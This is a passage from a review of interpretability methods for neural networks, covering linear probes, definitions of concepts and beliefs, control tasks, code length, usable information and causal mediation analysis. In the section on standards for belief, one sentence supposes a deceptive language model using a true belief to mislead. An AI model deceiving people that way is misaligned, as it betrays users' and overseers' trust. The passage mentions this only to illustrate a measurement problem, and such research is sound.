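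These findings refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as linear directions, but not the weak form, that networks represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form should be called a hypothesis, because almost nothing could refute it. They propose that researchers specify the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset in every claim.

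Whether circles count against linearity depends on how linearity is defined. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a circle of months is compatible with linearity because it lies in a two-dimensional plane, which is a linear object. They see the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. If someone re-describes the activations by multiplying them by a matrix A, a steering vector must also be multiplied by A, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. Both are lists of d numbers, so they look alike in code, but a steering vector and a probe that match in one description of the network may not match in another. Yao and colleagues give the example of a well-known experiment on how models refuse requests, in which the researchers added a vector to activations at its full length,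 then rescaled it to remove everything along its line. The researchers reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the vector's length matters only for adding.

Researchers have partly moved away from defining a concept as a single direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, define a concept with C values as a subspace of C − 1 directions taken from a probe's weights. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a paper on image models, distinguishes between whether a linear classifier can tell a concept's values apart and whether a fixed direction leads from one value to another. People often conflate these properties, but the first may hold without the second. So a good linear probe doesn't establish a direction in Park and colleagues' sense, and the lack of a direction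 doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

### Behaviours that a concept should support

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts are internal items that act as causes, apply to things in the world, combine to form thoughts and other concepts, are often learned, and are the same from one person to another. They turned most of these conditions into tests that a system can pass or fail, whatever its internal format. They dropped the condition on learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

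The system must be able to encode an image as an activation, predict a word from the activation, detect whether the activation contains a given concept, and ablate that concept. The experiments used a linear probe as the detector and the first step of iterative nullspace projection for ablation. The images belonged to 18 invented classes with names like "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy stroke. A dax, for example, was horizontal, oval and clean. The experiments covered five image models, three pretrained on other data and two trained from scratch.

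| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The model's labels follow the features that define each class | About 98% correct. With 99% of each class in one colour during training, pretrained models still got about 75% right on images that broke the link (chance is 5.6%) |
| Token of a type | One detector for "oval" works in combinations absent from its training | About 75% when each concept value appeared in only one training class, and better with more classes |
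| Modular | Ablating layout leaves shape and stroke detectable | Largely met, with some damage when the training covered few classes |
| Causal | Ablating layout makes the model guess about layout and nothing else | All five models failed |

After the ablation, the detector for layout did little better than chance, but the models still distinguished layouts far better than chance when they named the class. The prediction step must therefore have used information that the detector didn't use, as in network B. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may also form a separate symbol for a combination such as "oval and horizontal" and predict the word from that.

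Lovering and Pavlick checked whether simple concepts come before their combinations. Detectors recognised shapes and layouts at earlier layers than whole classes, and the overall error rates roughly matched. But until the last layer, the errors mostly fell on different images. If mistaking an oval for a rectangle caused the wrong class name, the two errors should have occurred together. They call the result inconclusive, because a model that can't distinguish two shapes may guess differently each time.

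The failure on causality may be due to the ablation method rather than the networks. The ablation removed only the most prominent linear direction, and further rounds damaged every concept, including those that should have stayed intact. The specification's main weakness is that its test results depend on both the network and the diagnostic tools, so a failure can't be attributed to one or the other. A better ablation method could change the result for the same network. Even passing all four tests would be limited evidence, because the concepts here combine only by "and". The tests don't cover combinations in which the same parts take different roles, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

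### Models of the world behind the data

Harding treats a concept as a property of the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, treat it as a property of whatever produced the input. A handwritten digit, for example, is a grid of grey pixels, but the world that produced it includes a person who meant to write a 7. Li and colleagues complain that research on probes doesn't always distinguish these two kinds of property.

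Their definition has three maps. An observation function α turns a state of the world w into data, such as a camera image of a living room. The upstream system h turns the data into an activation. A modelling function m reduces the world to something simpler, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The activation contains a world model if there is a map g such that

m(w) = g(h(α(w)))

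at least approximately, and both m and g are simple. For g, "simple" often means linear. Without this restriction the definition would be empty, because one could choose any g at all and call whatever it produced a model.

Li and colleagues' main example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The modelling function is a person's judgment of the reviewer's mood, and g just reads that neuron's value.

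Further conditions exclude results that would be true for uninteresting reasons:

- A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple map extracts it directly from the data. This is stricter than it sounds. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography, so a linear map of the world's cities inside a language model may owe little to the network.
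- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple map extracts it from the output. When researchers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, they shouldn't be surprised to find sentiment inside it.
- It is *causal* if its state determines some varying aspect of the output. Fixing the sentiment neuron at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made the text positive. A model that determines the whole output is causally complete, which Li and colleagues don't expect anyone to find in a large chatbot.
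- It is *local* if it works only for some states of the world, and they think this is probably the best one can hope for in a general-purpose system.

Formally, the causal condition is that one can predict part of the output from the world model. On ordinary sentences, x in network B would roughly meet this condition even though the network never uses x. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the condition on activations that no real input produces, which in practice means intervening.

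The learned condition is the most useful addition to Harding's framework, which has no direct counterpart. A probe that detects plural subjects because the word embeddings already mark plural nouns would satisfy Information, even though the layers in between had contributed nothing. The weak point is that "simple" is poorly defined. When no mathematical description of the world is available, Li and colleagues use functions that a person can understand, a class they admit is vague. It's also unclear how to judge whether a map from the data is as simple as a map from the activations when the data and activations differ greatly in dimension. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the network with a random upstream system, to see whether an equally simple g can recover the same model from it.

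### Standards for belief

Believing something means treating it as true, so a network can model a robot's position without having a belief about where the robot is. Chalmers calls the study of such attitudes in AI systems propositional interpretability. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would justify calling an internal state a belief. Economists often measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, which suits language models poorly because they can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a tag can meet to varying degrees.

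Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right where the model should have true beliefs. Otherwise, beliefs wouldn't help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where true statements are also accepted by scientists and easy to verify online. A probe may therefore track one of those properties instead of truth. Tests on negated statements exposed one such confusion, when the accuracy of some truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

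Coherence requires that the tags fit together. If a model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its tag. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model should not tag both answers as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because other properties, such as "believed by most Westerners", can be roughly coherent too.

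Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for cities, numbers and job applicants, so that researchers can read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from an experiment in which the direction for truth differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. They accept that better methods could reveal a uniformity that a single direction doesn't capture.

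The use criterion requires the model to rely on the tag in a way appropriate to a belief. For grammatical number, researchers can predict what an intervention should do. If they change "people" from plural to singular inside the model, "is" should become more likely than "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. An honest model can use a true belief to inform, while a deceptive one can use it to mislead, so changing that belief could alter their outputs in opposite ways.

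Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard corresponds to Harding's Information, and the two versions of Use are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Misrepresentation redundant for their purposes, because anything that can label a sentence as true can do so wrongly. Coherence and uniformity have no equivalent for grammatical number, which can't be negated or believed. The main weakness of the standards is that Use has no comprehensive test across domains. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this, explaining that nobody understands a language model's overall algorithm well enough to say what a given belief should lead it to do. Because the standards start from accuracy, they are also poorly suited, at least at first, to finding systematically false beliefs.

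### One result, several verdicts

Suppose a language model judges whether statements are true, and one of its middle layers contains two numbers, (p, q). For statements about cities, (p, q) is (1, 0) when the statement is true and (−1, 0) when it is false. For statements about arithmetic, it is (0, 1) when the statement is true and (0, −1) when it is false. Other numbers in the activation encode the topic. The model answers "true" with probability sigmoid(3(p + q)), which is 0.95 for every true statement and 0.05 for every false one.

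Park and colleagues' theorems don't hold for this layer. If a researcher applies their requirement to it anyway, truth doesn't meet the requirement. The step from false to true is (2, 0) for cities and (0, 2) for arithmetic, and these steps point in different directions. Truth about cities and truth about arithmetic would each qualify as a separate concept.

The model passes Lovering and Pavlick's test for grounding. It also passes their modular and causal tests, because setting p and q to zero leaves the topic readable and reduces the model's accuracy to chance. It fails their test for types, because a detector trained only on cities would read p and return 0.5 for every statement about arithmetic.

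The network meets Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, because the simple sum p + q gives the truth on both topics. The world model is also learned, at least for cities. "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" together contain the same words as "Paris is in Spain" and "Madrid is in France", so no weighted count of words can separate the true pair from the false one. The world model is also causal, but it isn't emergent, because the network's answer shows whether it took the statement to be true.

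Herrmann and Levinstein would score the tag high on accuracy and fairly high on use. They would have to test negations and combined statements before judging coherence. They would score it low on uniformity, since their own example of low uniformity is two topics whose truth directions are almost at right angles. Neither direction would help a researcher find out what the model believes about a third topic, such as medicine.

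## Specifying the concept and training a probe for it

Whichever definition of a concept researchers adopt, they usually start by collecting labelled examples and training a probe on them. They typically first state the concept and its possible values, collect inputs with each value, and break the correlations between the concept and other properties of those inputs. Then they choose a layer and a type of probe, train the probe, test it on new inputs (including some that differ from the training inputs in a planned way), and compare its score with baselines. A mistake at almost any step can produce a high score, so researchers need to know which other results would reveal it.

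### Stating the concept

Suppose the concept is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the inputs are sentences cut off just before the verb. A researcher might begin with these four examples:

| Input | Subject plural? | Last noun plural? |
|---|---|---|
| The dog near the tree | no | no |
| The dogs near the trees | yes | yes |
| The child with the toy | no | no |
| The children with the toys | yes | yes |

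The dataset fits both concepts equally well. Adding "The dog near the trees" and "The dogs near the tree" would separate them, but all six inputs would still fit a third concept, whether the first noun is plural. Ruling that out would take an input like "Near the trees, the dog."

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this problem is general. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything that falls under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. A set of examples is only part of an extension and is compatible with many meanings.

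One of Räz's cases is network dissection, which matches the image regions that most strongly activate a neuron against a fixed list of concepts. Its developers concluded that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had learned the concept *airplane*. Räz objects that the right concept may not be on the list. Even if the region shows an airplane, the network may have detected only a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

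Probes avoid the problem of the fixed list, because researchers can supply examples of any concept, but they still have the shiny tube problem. Räz suggests two partial remedies. Researchers can combine methods that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a probe and a technique that generates images that strongly activate part of the network. They can also build synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, and for the final classes.

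The argument is logically correct and applies to every finite dataset. But in practice, a researcher only has to rule out the rival concepts that could plausibly explain the results. Harding limits the list of control properties in the same way.

### Breaking correlations with other concepts

With artificial sentences, researchers can vary the concept independently of features a probe might mistake for it. For example, they can make singular and plural subjects appear equally often with singular and plural last nouns. With natural text, they can look for matched pairs. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity probe on paired texts so that it couldn't succeed by picking out offensive keywords.

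Held-out data from the same source is not enough to rule out a rival concept. Suppose the subject and the last noun agree in number in 90% of naturally occurring sentences. A probe that reads only the last noun will be right on 90% of new sentences from that source. On a crossed test set, where the two nouns disagree half the time, it will be right on only 50%, because it is wrong whenever they disagree. A score far below chance on the sentences where they disagree is a clear sign that the probe has learned the rival concept, since a probe with no relevant information would get about half of them right.

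If "dogs" appears in both the training and test data, a probe can memorise that "dogs" is plural. Keeping each noun in only one of the two sets prevents this.

### Choosing a layer and training the probe

The most common type of probe is linear. For a concept with two values, it calculates

P(Z = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in the activation h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. The main alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, which can detect combinations of numbers that a linear probe can't.

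In work on images, researchers often want the direction of w more than the probe's predictions. Kim and colleagues named this direction a concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018. It is perpendicular to the boundary between activations with the concept and activations without it. Their method, TCAV, reports the fraction of images for which a tiny step along the CAV would raise the network's predicted probability of some class. If the concept is irrelevant to the class, the fraction should be around 50%.

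Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to find concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 148 concepts, such as *car* and *building*, in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. Each probe was trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, but had far more than 100 weights. With so many more weights than images, every probe separated its training images perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes the concept. Many directions separate the same images perfectly, and the optimisation algorithm partly determines which one training finds.

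Another way to get a CAV is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. This works well with little data, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that extra data didn't improve it. If 99 of 100 horse photographs contain grass, their average activation will reflect the grass as well as the horse, and the one photograph without grass will hardly change it. A trained classifier can make more use of that photograph.

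Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and compare the scores. They should choose the layer using separate validation data, because the highest of many test scores is partly due to luck. The layer where the probe is most accurate may also not be the best one to study. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that stepping along the *dog* direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds for about 70% of images, which suggests the probe had captured something about dogs. Earlier research suggests that concepts become easier to decode in deeper layers, yet in several late layers stepping along the *dog* direction had no special effect on dog breeds.

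### Testing on shifted data

To find out how much a CAV depends on things that merely accompany the concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a second set of probes without any examples of the concept. For *horse*, they ran an ordinary probe on images without horses and collected those it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a new probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses. The new probe can recognize images of horses only through features they share with the false positives, such as pasture.

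Across the 148 concepts, these deliberately wrong probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The two kinds of direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for *sink* and *toilet*, which often appear in the same rooms.

In another test, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Probes trained to locate the object started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. Maps of the image regions the probes relied on showed that the *building* probe, oddly, responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because it was detecting sky.

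These results suggest that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned, at least for objects in photographs. But the drop to 55% doesn't show whether it is the probe or the network that depends on the background. The network itself may use the pasture to recognise a horse, in which case even a probe that read the network's representation perfectly would fail on a horse in front of a random background.

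A probe can also mislead when researchers treat its score as a measure of how much the network relies on a concept. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts, features that help a network get the right answer in its training data for the wrong reason. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a particular microscope-lens artifact. They then inserted the artifact into progressively more of the melanoma images in the dataset used to audit the classifier, raising the artifact's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

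The classifier stayed the same throughout and couldn't have learned to rely on the lens. Yet the linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total importance shared among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. This is probably because the last layers encode melanoma, and melanoma images in these datasets usually contain the lens. When a score changes with the audit data while the network stays fixed, at least part of the score comes from the data.

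Rane and colleagues propose analysing all the concepts together. Their method, ICON, finds the combination of concepts that varies most closely with some combination of the activations, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains. It then divides the layer's variance among the original concepts. When two correlated concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight. It reports any remaining variance as unexplained.

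ICON gave the lens a share of less than 1% in the last two layers of the clean classifier. When the researchers trained other classifiers with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma images, the lens's share at the output rose to 43%. In simulated images with known causes, they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6. The linear probe then gave the irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

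They also tested ICON on brain scans. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, but according to ICON it relied mostly on sex. When the network was retrained on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. For another network, which estimates age, the probe ranked employment status highest among concepts other than age. However, a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate after controlling for age and the other leading concepts.

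These checks make the criticism of probe scores convincing, but ICON calls for more caution. Its rule for shared variance is a convention that can hide a weaker concept the network uses. ICON also assumes that concepts are linear and only observes activations, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with further tests.

### What a low loss establishes

Earlier, the loss of a probe gave a lower bound on the mutual information between a concept and an activation. The proof is short. Let p(z | h) be the true probability of label z given activation h, and q(z | h) the probe's prediction. For any single example,

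−log2 q(z | h) = −log2 p(z | h) + log2 [p(z | h) / q(z | h)]

Averaging over examples turns the left side into the expected loss. The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy H(Z | h), and the second becomes the average KL divergence of q from p. This gives

expected loss = H(Z | h) + average D_KL(p ‖ q)

The divergence is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log2(q/p), weighted by p, is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The loss is therefore at least H(Z | h), which gives the bound.

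For example, if the true probability that a subject is plural, given its activation, is 0.9 and the probe predicts 0.8, the expected loss is 0.522 bits. Uncertainty that no probe could remove accounts for 0.469 bits, and the probe's error accounts for the other 0.053.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the one with the lowest loss, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. This contradicted the standard advice to keep probes simple.

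They then showed that this aim may not be worth pursuing. Processing can lose information about a concept but can't create it, so the activations contain no more information about the concept than the sentence does. But if every sentence produces different activations, someone could in principle work out the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either. In symbols, with S for the sentence,

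I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; h(S)) ≥ I(Z; h⁻¹(h(S))) = I(Z; S)

All the quantities must therefore be equal. Ignoring rounding, different inputs are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same activations, whether or not the network is trained. A strong enough probe with enough data would then succeed for any concept that the input determines. We would learn something about language from its success but nothing about the network, so Harding has to limit which probes count.

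The same paper found that real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. BERT's estimated advantage was positive in five languages and slightly negative in the other six. The theory rules out a negative advantage because BERT's activations also identify the word, so a negative estimate is a sign that the BERT probe failed to extract information that was there.

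Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract the information, though they didn't propose a measure themselves.

### Baselines for how easy the concept is to extract

The best-known baseline is slightly older than this objection. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks:

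| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real tags and much better at memorising. In identifying which word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored slightly higher on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). When a probe does about as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy alone is little evidence about the network. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes, mostly failed to make the MLPs more selective.

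Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe's accuracy was 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Accuracy on the second layer was only 0.3 points higher than on the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6. This suggests that probes on the second layer relied less on recognising individual words.

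Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. But memorising is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn which words are nouns. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because the network's activations may help with those labels too.

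Researchers have adapted control tasks to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

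Selectivity guards against memorising, but it doesn't guard against a confound unless the control includes that confound, as the position control did. A probe for *dog* that has learned only fluffiness would score well on real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective for the wrong concept. In their survey, Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that an activation genuinely encodes the property, which seems too strong.

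#### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it performs once trained. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a good probe, she could send each label in −log2 q(z | h) bits, which is the probe's loss on that label. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give it to him.

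In the online version of this scheme, Alice sends the first small block of labels without using a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁·log2 K + the loss on each later block, using the probe trained on the blocks before it

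A concept that a probe can learn from a few examples has a short code. The variational version instead directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights in the code length, and it gave similar results.

Using Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large MLP, Voita and Titov found a much bigger difference in code length than in accuracy:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in kilobits, real / random tags |
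|---|---|---|
| 0 (before context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still needed a longer code, so they were harder to learn. Code length was also more stable than accuracy when the size of the probe changed. But code length shares one weakness with selectivity, since an easily learned confound also has a short code.

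#### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, changes the definition of information instead. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it's useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Usable information is therefore relative to a family V of allowed probes:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

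H_V(Z | h) is the lowest expected loss that any probe in V can reach with the activation h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest that any probe in V can reach without h. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h) is the ordinary mutual information between Z and h.

Suppose an activation contains two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they have the same sign. The mutual information between the activation and the concept is 1 bit. A linear probe minimizes its loss by predicting 0.5 every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer calculates the product ab, a linear probe can read the concept directly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this rise is consistent with the rule that processing can't create information, because it only makes existing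 information easier to use. In an experiment on the original activation, a linear probe would perform at chance and an MLP probe would succeed.

This answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection, because an untrained network may preserve the whole sentence while making little of it usable to a linear probe. Researchers can also measure how much an activation adds to what a probe could already predict from another variable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines this as usable conditional information, which would be a natural way to test whether an activation helps to predict the subject's number beyond what the last noun reveals. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which is negative when the prediction would have been better without the input. All of these results depend on V, so a report of usable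 information has to specify which probes were allowed.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) treats probing as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because judging probes only by accuracy favours very complex ones and judging them only by simplicity favours ones that learn nothing. Researchers can plot accuracy against complexity and keep each probe that no simpler probe matches in accuracy. One set of activations is better than another if its probes are more accurate at every level of complexity. If the two curves cross, which set is better depends on how complex a probe the researcher allows, and testing only one probe would hide this.

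### Concepts that the network does not need

A probe that passes every baseline may still have decoded a concept that the network doesn't need, like depth in the bracket-sequence models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained models on versions of a task that either did or didn't require a property such as tense, subject number or object number. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so the property hadn't come from embeddings trained on other text.

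This failure doesn't show up in the probe's accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues could detect it only because they had trained comparison models that didn't need the property, and training such models is rarely practical at the scale of a large language model.

Palit and colleagues (2026) approximated part of the computation of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with many separate components, then traced which components contributed to a probe's score and which to the next word. On toxic prompts, removing the components that contributed only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but only reduced the probe's average score to 101.8.

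Palit and colleagues conclude that the model detects toxicity and chooses its next word through separable mechanisms. Part of this result follows from their selection method, which excluded from the probe's group every component they had traced to the next word. They also looked only at the most likely next word, but a model could use its detection of toxicity later in the reply. Some components contributed to both the probe and the next word, and removing them changed the word on 38% of toxicity prompts and 67% of prompts about truth. So these probes, like the one for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, partly relied on components that affect the output.

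## Choosing what to intervene on: what the surveys offer

Once a probe has passed its checks, the next step is to change the activation and see whether the output changes. An activation in a large language model contains thousands of numbers, so the researcher has to decide which to change. The options include a whole layer, a single neuron, an attention head, or a direction that runs across many neurons. The fullest guide to this choice is *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the research by the part of the network studied. Most earlier surveys sorted it by technique, but Mueller and colleagues argue that techniques applied to the same kind of part share its basic strengths and weaknesses.

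### From lesions to targeted edits

Millière and Buckner describe how interventions on neural networks became more precise. In the 1980s, researchers disabled neurons at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. Others disabled particular neurons to work out their function, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions. The results are hard to interpret when a network spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many concepts, because removing one neuron disturbs several concepts at once. Newer methods edit a pattern across many neurons, for example by erasing the information a probe can read or by replacing part of the activation with the corresponding part from another input.

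Millière and Buckner justify these methods with the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. Causation, unlike correlation, has a direction, so if X causes Y, changing Y does not change X. Woodward's test for a direct cause holds every other variable fixed, but when a researcher changes the activation at layer ten, the later layers can change too. A change in the output therefore shows that the layer-ten activation is a cause of the output, but usually not a direct one.

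### Total, indirect and direct effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's influence on the output passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator. Statisticians and computer scientists developed it well before anyone used it on language models. According to Mueller and colleagues, it became popular in interpretability in 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to score individual neurons and attention heads.

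The analysis needs two inputs, s and s′, and a measure m of the output. For example, s could be "The keys", s′ could be "The key", and m could be the log-odds of "are" over "is" as the next word. If z(s) is the mediator's value on input s, then

total effect = m(s′) − m(s)

indirect effect = m(s, with z set to z(s′)) − m(s)

direct effect = m(s′, with z kept at z(s)) − m(s)

The indirect effect is the influence that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the influence that bypasses it.

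Suppose a small network's activation is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the log-odds of "are" are 2x + y. "The keys" produces (1, 1) and "The key" produces (−1, −1). With x as the mediator, the effects are:

| Run | Activation | Log-odds of "are" | Change from "The keys" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys", unchanged | (1, 1) | 3 | |
| Total effect | (−1, −1) | −3 | −6 |
| Indirect effect through x | (−1, 1) | −1 | −4 |
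| Direct effect, bypassing x | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 |

Two thirds of the total effect passes through x. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total here because the log-odds are a weighted sum of x and y, but they don't always.

Now suppose the log-odds are 3 times the larger of x and y. The total effect is still −6, but replacing x alone changes nothing because y is still 1, and replacing y alone changes nothing because x is still 1. Each number has an indirect effect of zero, although replacing both produces the whole effect. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers intervene on one attention head in a real model, other heads sometimes compensate, which some call the Hydra effect. An indirect effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

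A large indirect effect has a different limitation, because it shows that a change in the input affects the output through a component, but not which concept that component carries. In the example, we have reason to think that x carries grammatical number because the two inputs differ only in number. If they also differed in other ways, x could have the same effect while carrying something else. In Harding's terms, mediation analysis tests Use, and the researcher needs a probe or a well-designed pair of inputs to establish Information.

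The replacement value also determines which components a search finds. Mueller and colleagues point out that using values from a matched input is precise, but finds only the components that respond to that one contrast. Replacing components with a constant, such as their average value, finds any that affect the behaviour, whatever the reason. For example, replacing a neuron that detects the word "dog" with a constant could make "is" less likely after "The dog", even though the neuron has no general role in verb agreement.

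### Layers, neurons, heads and directions

Mueller and colleagues judge mediators by four criteria, and no unit scores best on all of them. A mediator should involve as little of the network as possible (sparsity), apply to a wide range of inputs (generality), account for the behaviour of interest and little else (selectivity), and remain true to what the original network does (faithfulness). Selectivity in this sense is similar to the selectivity of an intervention and unrelated to a probe's accuracy on random labels.

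Whole layers are easy to test because a model has only a few dozen of them. But everything the network passes on about the input goes through each layer, so replacing an entire layer at every word position has the same effect as replacing the input. The indirect effect therefore always equals the total effect, and measuring it reveals nothing about what the layer contains. Layers are more useful for narrowing down a search or for editing a model without understanding it in detail.

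Intervening on part of a layer is more informative, though it may still be too coarse to isolate a concept. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example using a transformer that classifies sounds. They saved the output of one submodule in the first block while the model processed a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it while the model processed rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. The same swap worked in the second and third blocks. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early submodules are causally responsible for the prediction, which is reasonable for this pair of sounds. But the submodule's output probably contains most of what distinguishes the two recordings, so the swap doesn't show whether pitch, loudness or something else changed the answer.

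Neurons are much finer units, and a researcher can still test them one by one. Their main drawback is polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Testing groups of neurons might help if a concept is spread over a few of them, but the number of possible groups grows very fast, and twenty neurons already form more than a million.

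Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between word positions. They are a natural choice for studying how a verb gets information from a distant subject, or a closing bracket from its opener. Millière and Buckner describe a well-understood case, the induction head. When a word appears for the second time, this head finds what followed it the first time and makes that continuation more likely. The head performs this operation on whatever words it receives, so it would be misleading to say it represents any one of them. Most heads also have several roles, which are hard to separate because a head's output is a vector.

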